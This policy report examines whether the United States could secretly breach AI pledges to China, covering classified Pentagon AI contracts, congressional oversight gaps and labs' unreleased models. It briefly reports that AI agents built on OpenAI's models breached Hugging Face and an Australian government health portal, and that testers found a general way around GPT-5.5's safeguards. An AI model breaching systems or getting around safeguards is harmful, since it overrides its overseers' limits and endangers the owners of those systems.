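# Could the United States secretly break an AI pledge? Classified programs, unreleased models and the limits of American transparency

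## The claim that an American breach would be seen

Since late 2024, the United States and China have made a few short public commitments to each other about artificial intelligence (AI). They cover human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a channel for discussing AI incidents, and the role people must play in military decisions. None is a treaty. The latest came from a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a story from VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. In this report, a *pledge* is any public commitment by a government about AI, whether or not it is legally binding.

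Whether Washington should make more and stricter AI pledges often depends on the risk of cheating. A common American argument is that if both governments promised not to build AI beyond some limit, or not to let it make certain kinds of decisions, China could break the promise in secret and the United States would risk exposure. The Communist Party controls the press and the courts, and a Chinese engineer who noticed a violation would have no safe way to report it. An American violation would require money from Congress, engineers who can resign and talk, and companies that depend on advertising what their models can do. Reporters would investigate, and somebody would probably sue. American officials know this, so they would mostly not try. The pledge would then constrain only the United States, and China would be assured of American compliance without sending inspectors. The argument doesn't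 require perfect openness, only a chance of exposure high enough to deter officials.

Some writers make part of this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go furthest, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat. Beijing knows, they write, that rules "will be obeyed, more or less, in the United States", where domestic law backs treaties, and that Party members will make sure nobody obeys the same rules in China. They see the same imbalance in the Cold War, when Washington had to rely on deceptive opponents while its own institutions "precluded any form of cheating".

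Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States would hardly ever break a pledge, not that a breach would come to light. Their argument depends on legal enforcement at home, and American courts can enforce statutes and some treaties but not a statement from a leaders' meeting. So even if they are right about treaties, their reasoning doesn't apply to the AI pledges that exist. Their Cold War point is a historical claim that can be tested against the record of secret American programs. They also argue that inspection can't work for AI, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. By their own note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section with that passage, but they make the point elsewhere in the paper too: "Proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible." If so, Chinese inspectors could not verify American compliance any more than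 American inspectors could verify China's.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, came out the week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. It advised the United States to talk with China but sign nothing, citing two precedents. Japan openly left the Washington naval treaty system in 1934 and built as it liked, while the remaining parties had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons program. R Street fears that both could happen with AI, because a compliant research program is "indistinguishable" from a violating one. For the same reason, an American program that broke the rules would look compliant from Beijing. R Street presents the United States as the party that keeps its word, and gives no argument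 that anyone could tell if it didn't. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, give similar practical advice, recommending a modest exchange of technical best practices and no arms-control-style deal.

The clearest statement that American promises are easier to check than Chinese ones comes from trade. Jianli Yang (2025), a Chinese democracy activist, wrote that the tariff truce Trump and Xi reached in South Korea in autumn 2025 had an "asymmetry in verifiability". American concessions were "transparent, measurable, and reversible", while Chinese pledges were "vague, discretionary, and resistant to monitoring". This seems right for tariffs, but a tariff is a published rate that customs officers charge at the port, so traders would discover a broken promise with the next shipment even if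 the United States had no free press. Much of Yang's asymmetry comes from the kind of promise each side made. An American promise to keep humans "involved" in something would have the same faults he finds in the Chinese pledges.

### Open country, open activity, checkable activity

The claim that an American breach would be seen combines three properties that can exist separately. One is general openness, which includes a free press, independent courts and a legislature that can embarrass the president. The United States is far more open than China in this sense. VOA is funded by the US government, but its story on the Shenzhen meeting reports a Democratic member of Congress's call for a pause in advanced AI development a few lines above Trump's view that the technology is "almost completely good". Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, covered the same meeting and repeated the official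 sentence on AI almost word for word.

American openness does not necessarily extend to the particular activity that a pledge covers. The United States publishes its tariffs but not how its nuclear commanders would reach a launch decision or how a targeting program ranks its candidates. With AI models, the usual contrast between American openness and Chinese secrecy is even reversed. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observed that leading Chinese labs such as DeepSeek had committed fully to releasing their models openly, while the American frontier labs released only their less powerful ones that way.

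Another question is whether the other side can carry out *verification*, which means checking compliance by agreed or independent means rather than relying on what a party says or accidentally reveals. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are easier to check. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate on Now* (2026) argues that researchers anywhere can inspect and evaluate them, whereas closed models require trust. China, the more closed country, therefore has the more checkable products. But downloading a released model reveals nothing about a stronger one that a Chinese lab has kept back, or about what the Chinese army does with either.

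Nuclear energy is a clearer example of the same split. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of the international AI treaty proposal *A Narrow Path*, doubts that China would ever tolerate a truly independent AI regulator. But it also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency conducts treaty-based inspections in China's civil nuclear sector. Those inspections required an agreement about which sites inspectors may enter and what they count there, but not a free press.

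A leak to an American newspaper can't do the same job. It gives Beijing an allegation that the White House may deny and that Chinese officials can't investigate in person. A lack of press reports is even weaker evidence, because it indicates compliance only to the extent that a breach would probably have caused a scandal, and that probability is in dispute.

### The pledges that exist

The oldest of the three dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Werbach writes that the two "signed an agreement", but they only made a statement, with no treaty behind it. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, proposed a military AI dialogue that would build on the statement in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The pledge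 covers only the decision to use the weapons, so software that sorts early-warning data or drafts the options a president chooses from seems to fall outside it.

The incident channel and the dialogue came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The American texts use "SI", for "super intelligence", because Trump dislikes the word "artificial"; the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order replacing the older term. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the White House as saying that the countries had set up a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and had agreed on a channel for SI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this beside the text from China's State Council, which calls it the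 "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says it would next meet *in* November. The two versions otherwise nearly match, and here, at least, each government put the pledge in writing.

They don't promise much, though. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would count or what notice each side would owe the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Until they do, it is hard to say what a breach would be. A government that stayed quiet about an incident would violate the spirit of the agreement but no stated duty. Trump also set limits straight after the summit. CBS News reported in *Trump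 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that he told reporters the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said of sharing AI with China, "I'm not looking to open it up".

The Shenzhen understanding is the most focused on military use of the three and the worst documented. Its source is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him directly, and his wording shifts. He first said the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then added in the same sentence that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being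 involved".

These are different pledges. An air-defence battery whose software shoots down a single drone without human approval would violate the "any military decisions" wording and probably neither of the others. The version about launching an operation leaves open what the software may do once the operation is under way. "Involved" is also easy to satisfy in all of them, since an officer who approves forty targets in a minute is involved.

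The Chinese account has no military clause. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official readout, contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the technology's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". "Control" is stronger than "involved", and the sentence covers all AI rather than weapons alone. But the readout attributes the statement only to Xi. It uses the words "the two sides agreed" for an action plan on relations in general, but not for AI. Bessent could still be right, since leaders can agree on things that neither side writes down, but Beijing has not publicly adopted his version.

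No American text of the agreement has appeared. On 20 November, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, noted that the United States had yet to publish its own account of the talks, and four days later VOA still found the agreement only in Bessent's interview. Trump's public remarks at Shenzhen pointed away from binding rules. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his warning that regulation could hamper innovation, along with Xi's call for human control. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice, and the next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the agreement lacks defined limits on which decisions must stay in human hands,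 and that without them commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

### Seen by whom, and how soon

An *undetected breach* is an act that breaks a pledge and stays unknown to the other side for long enough to matter. The claim that "it would come out" does not specify who would learn of the breach or when.

For a pledge to China, Beijing is the audience that matters most. If the American public learns of a breach, Beijing learns the same day. But members of Congress who hear about a secret program in a closed briefing can't lawfully tell the public or a foreign government, though they may object or cut its money. Congressional oversight may therefore do a good deal to prevent breaches without giving Beijing anything to rely on. Beijing could also learn of a breach through its own spies and keep quiet to protect them, while Americans went on believing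 the pledge was being kept. Sometimes the victim of a breach reveals it. After agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, as VOA recounted in its October story. The claim that a breach would be seen is probably safest for pledges about harm that crosses a border, since exposure doesn't depend on American insiders.

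How quickly a breach must be detected depends on the pledge. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital; notice of that is useful within hours but of little use a month later. If either country handed a nuclear decision to software, the other would need to know before a crisis. For a limit on building more capable systems, Trump's estimate of the American lead over China gives a rough measure. In September he put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News. If he is about right, a hidden program that ran twelve to eighteen months ahead of an agreed limit could gain as much ground as the entire current lead, and a newspaper story two years later would come after the United States had already benefited.

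## Classified military and intelligence AI

As Scott Bessent describes it, the Shenzhen understanding is about military decisions, which American forces increasingly prepare with software that runs on secret networks. When the Pentagon hires a company to supply a commercial AI model, outsiders usually learn of the deal and how much the Pentagon may spend, and they can sometimes get parts of the contract months later. Once the model is running on a secret network, they depend on official announcements and leaks.

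### What the government keeps secret

American officials mark information confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much harm they expect its release to do. Ordinary clearance is not enough for a *special access program*, a classified program whose existence or contents the government reveals only to people on a named list. The existence of an "unacknowledged" program is itself secret. Federal law requires the Pentagon to report its special access programs to the congressional defence committees every year and to give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. For the most sensitive programs, the defence secretary may skip the normal report and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. If officials wanted to hide an AI program from Beijing and from most of Congress, they could place it in this most sensitive category. Outsiders cannot tell how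 much AI work these programs already contain.

Spending is easier to see, at least in total. After each fiscal year the government publishes its total intelligence budget, but almost nothing about how the agencies divided the money. The Pentagon's budget also has classified lines. Public contract data give at least a rough picture of spending on commercial AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) examined nine notable AI firms and found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for their work in the last fiscal year, under contracts with much higher ceilings. It also reported that the Pentagon was favouring Other Transaction agreements, which avoid much of the ordinary procurement process.

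The administration asked Congress to raise the budget of one Pentagon group working on autonomous systems from $225 million to $55 billion for fiscal year 2027. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, took both numbers from an American military newspaper, so Chinese researchers can already tell without spying that the United States plans to spend heavily on autonomy. But no current pledge forbids that, and a budget line doesn't show whether a person will approve each strike.

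American civilian agencies have to publish lists of their uses of AI, but the rule leaves out national security systems, a legal category that covers intelligence work, military command, weapons, and systems that handle classified information. In October 2024 Joe Biden signed NSM-25, a memorandum requiring agencies to inventory their "high impact" national security AI every year. Patel (2025) pointed out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that the memorandum had no provision for making those inventories public.

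Biden's memorandum came with a published framework that banned some uses of AI, including removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made a similar pledge a month later. In June 2026 Trump signed a replacement, NSPM-11, and the White House described the old memorandum as outdated and burdensome. ExecutiveGov (2026), a trade publication, reported that the new directive also replaced the guidance associated with the old one. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new directive contains no comparable framework. The change didn't by itself allow anyone to hand nuclear decisions to software, because Congress had written a similar principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. But Beijing lost a detailed public list of prohibited uses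 that it could have checked later reports against.

### The agreements of 1 May 2026

In July 2025, the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each contract was worth up to $200 million. Of the four, only Anthropic had models in use for classified work at the time, through a partnership with Palantir, a software firm whose Maven system helps the military find and strike targets.

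The larger move came on 1 May 2026, when the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements, announced in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, placed the companies' technology on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Pentagon uses Impact Levels to rate how sensitive the data in a cloud computing system may be. Level 5 is for controlled but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for secret information. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

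On the day of the announcement, the public learned which companies were involved, how secret the networks were, and that the condition of use was "lawful operational use". The War Department also said that its unclassified AI platform, GenAI.mil, had reached more than 1.3 million people in five months, but it gave no such number for the classified networks.

The Pentagon gave reporters little more information. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalising the details. DefenseScoop couldn't establish which companies already had authorisation to run their models on the classified networks, and the Pentagon didn't answer its questions (*DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). The Miami Herald reported that the department wouldn't disclose what it was paying each company. Outsiders had no product to examine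 from one of the eight, the Nvidia-backed startup Reflection. It had not yet publicly released an AI model, as Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, noted in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that July.

The detail most relevant to the Shenzhen pledge comes from an Associated Press story carried by Newsmax. One company's agreement reportedly called for human oversight of any mission in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and required uses consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. AP's source was a person familiar with the agreement who was not authorized to discuss it publicly, and the story didn't identify the company. For a Chinese official trying to check whether the United States keeps humans "involved", this clause is the nearest thing to a written American commitment about these models. But the official couldn't read it or learn what counts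 as oversight, and would have no reason to assume that the other seven companies had a similar clause.

Information about Google's terms came the same way. The Fudan analysis cites a Reuters report, based on a story in The Information, that Google agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose". The deal reportedly also included language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Journalists had to guess at the remaining companies' terms. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* states that the other seven had "presumably" accepted the same usage terms as OpenAI.

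### A public fight over a hidden contract

The best evidence for American openness in this area is a dispute that the Pentagon would probably have preferred to keep quiet. DefenseScoop reported that tensions between the Pentagon and Anthropic rose in early 2026 over whether and how the military was using Anthropic's Claude models in certain operations. Anthropic then refused to sign a follow-up deal for classified networks unless the contract prohibited use for domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the models for any lawful purpose. In March, Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries, and the administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued. A federal court refused to lift the label in April, and another ruling overturned it in August, according to The Intercept's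 *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

In a closed political system, outsiders would not have learned of this dispute or which two uses the company objected to. The dispute also led OpenAI to defend its own classified deal in public. It reached that deal on 27 February, published a defence the next day and has since repeated three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. In a leaked memo, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater". Any foreign government could learn from this that the United States military wanted fewer contractual limits on autonomous weapons than one of its main suppliers would accept.

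But the contract stayed out of public view throughout, so outsiders knew the two positions without being able to read the disputed clauses. The argument became public because a company refused, and the eight companies that signed in May had no comparable reason to talk. NSPM-11 has since made refusing riskier. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the directive orders agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A supplier with qualms might reasonably decide to raise them in private or drop them.

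The dispute also brought out press reports of how the government had actually used Anthropic's models. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the operation of 3 January that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. In March it reported that Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Breaking Defense mentioned a report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model not yet available to the public, after the administration had tried to keep the company out of government work. If these reports are right, a public order from the defence secretary was a poor guide to what happened on classified networks in the following weeks. A foreign government would have reason to wonder how well a public pledge would predict practice, though it would also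 have noticed that American newspapers found out within weeks.

A company that supplies AI for classified work may know no more than the press about how the military uses it. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in a strike that killed schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, and he replied that he didn't know. Before the May agreements, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work, arguing that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. The engineers who built a model may not see how soldiers use it on classified networks, which weakens any argument that relies on engineers noticing a breach and resigning.

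### What The Intercept got by suing

The *Freedom of Information Act* (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, but its exemptions include classified material and confidential business information. Foreigners can use it too, although a 2002 amendment bars the intelligence agencies from giving records to foreign governments. The Intercept, an investigative news site, requested the Pentagon's final contracts with AI companies under the act. It sued to get them, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and published its findings on 8 September 2026.

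The lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and on later amendments. All four companies had agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, which could brief them on missions, threats and its plans for AI. The companies promised to provide forecasts of the risks their upcoming models might pose. An amendment dated 27 February allowed OpenAI to place its engineers in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, to help government staff use its system. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first time anyone had spelled out the collaboration so explicitly.

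The original contracts became public fourteen months after they were signed, and OpenAI's February amendment became public a little over six months after signing. If the American lead is as long as Trump claims, a six-month delay would still leave Beijing time to respond to a breach, provided the papers revealed one.

The government blacked out many pages of the contract papers, including the descriptions of products that the Pentagon added as the project grew, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment, which is probably where a reader would first look to learn whether a person must approve what the model recommends. The papers on Google and xAI have no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts covering classified networks, so the absence means little so far.

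Readers also can't tell from a redaction how sensitive the hidden text is. It could describe an illegal use of a model, or it could be wording that an official covered out of habit. The Pentagon itself has blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction," in a memo that proposes using AI to help run them (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

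Even the text that the government released was disputed. Commercial models refuse certain requests, such as help in planning an attack, and in one released document the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes The Intercept's attempt to confirm the document's status. The clause appeared in a contract update labelled P00003. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version with that label. The Intercept had asked only for executed contracts, not drafts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard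 the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

OpenAI says that the document was an early draft, that it rejected the clause and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* reported that a Pentagon representative later denied that the phrase appears in any active contract, but OpenAI did not release the full contract. OpenAI's account may well be true, but that would mean the government sent a draft in response to a request that excluded drafts, and its own lawyer then vouched for it. If the account is false, both OpenAI and the Pentagon misdescribed a signed agreement. Either way, the document shows that the Pentagon wanted such a model, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed the language.

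For pledges, I think the more important result is how hard it was to settle a simple matter of fact. A news organisation in a lawsuit against the government could not establish whether a particular page was the contract. Chinese officials would have only the page and the two denials, and they could not question anyone under oath.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI makes secret national security decisions even harder to oversee. She made the argument in *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay that preceded her 2025 book of the same name. The public can't check these decisions itself, so it relies on overseers such as congressional committees, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general. Thin staffing and politics hamper the committees, and the courts largely defer to the president. Even if overseers get access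 to an AI system, its users and often its programmers can't tell why it made a recommendation. An overseer might learn that a program proposed a target but be unable to judge whether the proposal was lawful, or who was at fault if it was wrong.

Deeks writes about American democracy, but her argument also applies to promises made to other countries. Classification can keep Beijing from learning that a pledge has been broken, and the opacity of the software can keep the people who broke it from noticing. For example, a government may have promised that humans will stay in control of strikes, but an officer who accepts nearly everything a targeting program suggests may have stopped exercising any judgment without realising it. Examining the model wouldn't settle whether this had happened. An inspector would need records of how long each review took and how often officers said no. The Fudan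 analysis similarly argues that human judgment counts only if the operator has adequate information, enough time, a real veto and traceable records.

Public information about the Iran campaign shows the scale of the strikes and some of the damage, but not what part AI played in a particular strike. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in May that the Maven system had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which he presented as a success. You can't tell from that number, or from the aftermath of a strike, how many people checked each target or for how long. An explosion at a school in Minab on 28 February killed at least 165 people, and an anonymous American official thought it "very likely" that the United States was responsible. The Fudan analysis declines to blame AI, because the public material can't show that a particular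 model or Maven led to the hit.

In a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank at New York University, accepts its diagnosis but doubts several of its remedies. Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI modelled on the rules for covert action, under which presidents report secret operations to the intelligence committees. Patel objects that such rules assume a distinct event to report. Software that supports battlefield command may run continuously, so Congress would first have to decide which decisions or incidents require notice. The AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves open which incidents require notice. Patel also asks whether legislators would have the expertise to evaluate the reports.

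Deeks counts technology companies, along with foreign allies and state governments, among the outside actors who could restrain the government. Patel doubted that the companies would, because they were pushing to bring AI into national security and warning against regulation. Anthropic's refusal, half a year after her review, is a counterexample, though the May agreements fit her prediction better. Allies may see more than companies do. But Deeks notes that such partners have often promised not to reveal what they know, so a worried ally would more likely complain to Washington than inform Beijing.

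Patel is more hopeful about forcing documents into the open. She notes that Congress once required a declassification review of important opinions from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises some American spying. The public learned from the redacted opinions how certain long-hidden surveillance programs worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court. She infers that the government can release more about national security AI than people commonly assume. This seems right, and it implies that much of the present secrecy is a policy Congress could change, though that possibility does not help a pledge until Congress acts.

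### What Congress learns

The main American rule on human control of weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that, contrary to a common belief, American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Under the directive, the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. This can mean broad human involvement in deciding how and why to use a weapon, without manual control of it. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, and Patel notes that the directive does not say who defines it. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observes that even the meaning of "autonomous weapon" is disputed.

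The directive requires three senior officials to approve a covered autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officials at that level must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy defence secretary may waive the review for "urgent military need". The directive leaves out autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. A program that ranks targets for human officers seems to fall into the last group. Shenzhen's "any military decisions" wording would cover all of these, so a system could violate the pledge, as Bessent first phrased it, without entering the Pentagon's review.

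Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to report on how it applies the directive. Since the defence act for fiscal year 2024, the secretary has had to tell the defence committees about any change to it within 30 days. Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, listing every lethal autonomous weapon that officials have approved, rejected or exempted from review, or are still reviewing (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws). Under the newest requirement, from the fiscal 2026 act, the secretary must notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*).

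These are real checks, because a deputy secretary who waived the review to rush out an autonomous weapon would have to explain the waiver within a month to legislators of both parties, who control the funding.

The Chinese government learns almost nothing from these reports, however. The law requires both kinds of report to be unclassified but allows a classified annex, and the reports go to the committees with no requirement that anyone publish them. The first list was due by 31 December 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials still had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons or had already done so. Some legislators may therefore know the answer, but the public can't. Their staff can be prosecuted for revealing what is in the annex, because the system is meant to let Congress supervise the military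 without informing foreign governments.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May that the autonomous weapons policy "absolutely needs updating", and cited lessons from Iran. New Kerala's *Trump Signs Major AI Directive for US Military, Intelligence Security Framework* (2026) reported that NSPM-11 then ordered a new version within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September. The duty to report waivers covers any successor to the directive, so a rewrite wouldn't end it. But a looser directive would require fewer waivers, so the committees would receive fewer notices even if the weapons became more autonomous.

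Other agencies have weaker reporting duties. The Department of Homeland Security revised its public AI policy in September 2026. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reported that the department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement, including bans on particular uses, within the limits of law and government-wide policy. The policy covers the department's intelligence units and national security systems. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* quoted Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, as saying that the officer can grant waivers with "no notice to Congress or the public".

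Congress doesn't always get the information it asks for, either. Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth in March and again on 6 July. In the second letter, she complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that its AI contracts allow all lawful operational use on classified systems. She asked for the full terms with all eight companies, and whether the military used or planned to use AI in any context without human oversight. Her letter is public, so Beijing could learn that, two months after the announcement, a senator found the Pentagon secretive and was asking many of the questions Chinese officials would ask.

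Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have access that senators often lack. They report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency, and they publish many of their unclassified findings. The defence secretary can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, although Congress must then be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. The Brennan Center says the Pentagon has also sharply cut the offices that test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians. These dismissals and cuts leave fewer people able to discover a breach. The Brennan Center also says that companies' ownership of their systems may keep even the Pentagon from the data it needs to monitor them.

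The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, publishes much of its work. In October 2026 it reported on ten of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is building, some of them designed to identify targets automatically. It asked the officials in charge how they applied the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after its deployment. The principles come from a memo and aren't binding, so none of this was illegal, and some projects were at an early stage. A Chinese inspector could not have obtained such candid answers, and China's auditors are unlikely to publish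 any like them. But the survey covered only about three percent of the projects and relied on officials' accounts of their own work. The office that promotes the principles across the Pentagon had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and the GAO judged that the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

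## Unreleased models used inside American labs

The companies that supply AI to the Pentagon's classified networks also run *unreleased models*, which are trained models that the public cannot use, though the lab, selected partners or the government may. Trade secrecy, rather than classification, usually keeps these models hidden. No current pledge between Washington and Beijing limits them. But a pledge to stay below some level of capability would apply to them before it applied to any model on sale, so Beijing would need some way of knowing what the labs have.

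The gap between unreleased and public models seems to be large. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than those they have released. Employees who worry about safety may be the most likely to talk to a reporter, but neither company disputed the gap in its quoted reply.

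### From training to release

A lab first trains a model on a vast amount of text, then shapes its behaviour with further training. This includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns rewards for passing tests. The lab saves versions of the model along the way. Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview from several points in training, according to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety published on 7 April 2026. The company also kept a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Outsiders see almost nothing at this stage. They can tell that a company has built a large data centre, but not which model it is training there or how well the training is going.

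Labs can start using a model before they finish training it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company began training a new internal model on 28 August and began using it on famous unsolved mathematics problems on 1 September. When a further-trained version became available, OpenAI switched its agents (copies of the model that work on their own with tools) to it. A pledge that took effect only once training was complete would not have covered any of this work.

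*Internal deployment* means a lab's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's systems. OpenAI mentioned in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that its staff had been using the model for weeks. During internal deployment, the public knows only what the company announces and what employees leak.

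Labs may also give a model to outside testers before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several groups, including government organisations, to test it for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Testers learn far more than the public but don't always get to test the final version. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it found a general way around the safeguards with six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

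Labs offer some models only to selected partners. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for defensive cybersecurity. In June 2026, Anthropic released its next large model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block it from high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, is the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. Outsiders can therefore test Fable 5 but cannot directly see how the model behaves without those safeguards.

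Outsiders can test a released model for themselves or train on its outputs, but they can do neither with a model that has never left the lab. Even after release, the American government may try to keep foreigners out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an order that used export-control law to bar "foreign nationals" from Fable 5, over fears that adversaries would get around its safeguards. Chinese companies seem to reach American models anyway. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that in July 2026 senior Trump officials accused several of them of training their own systems on the outputs of Claude and ChatGPT.

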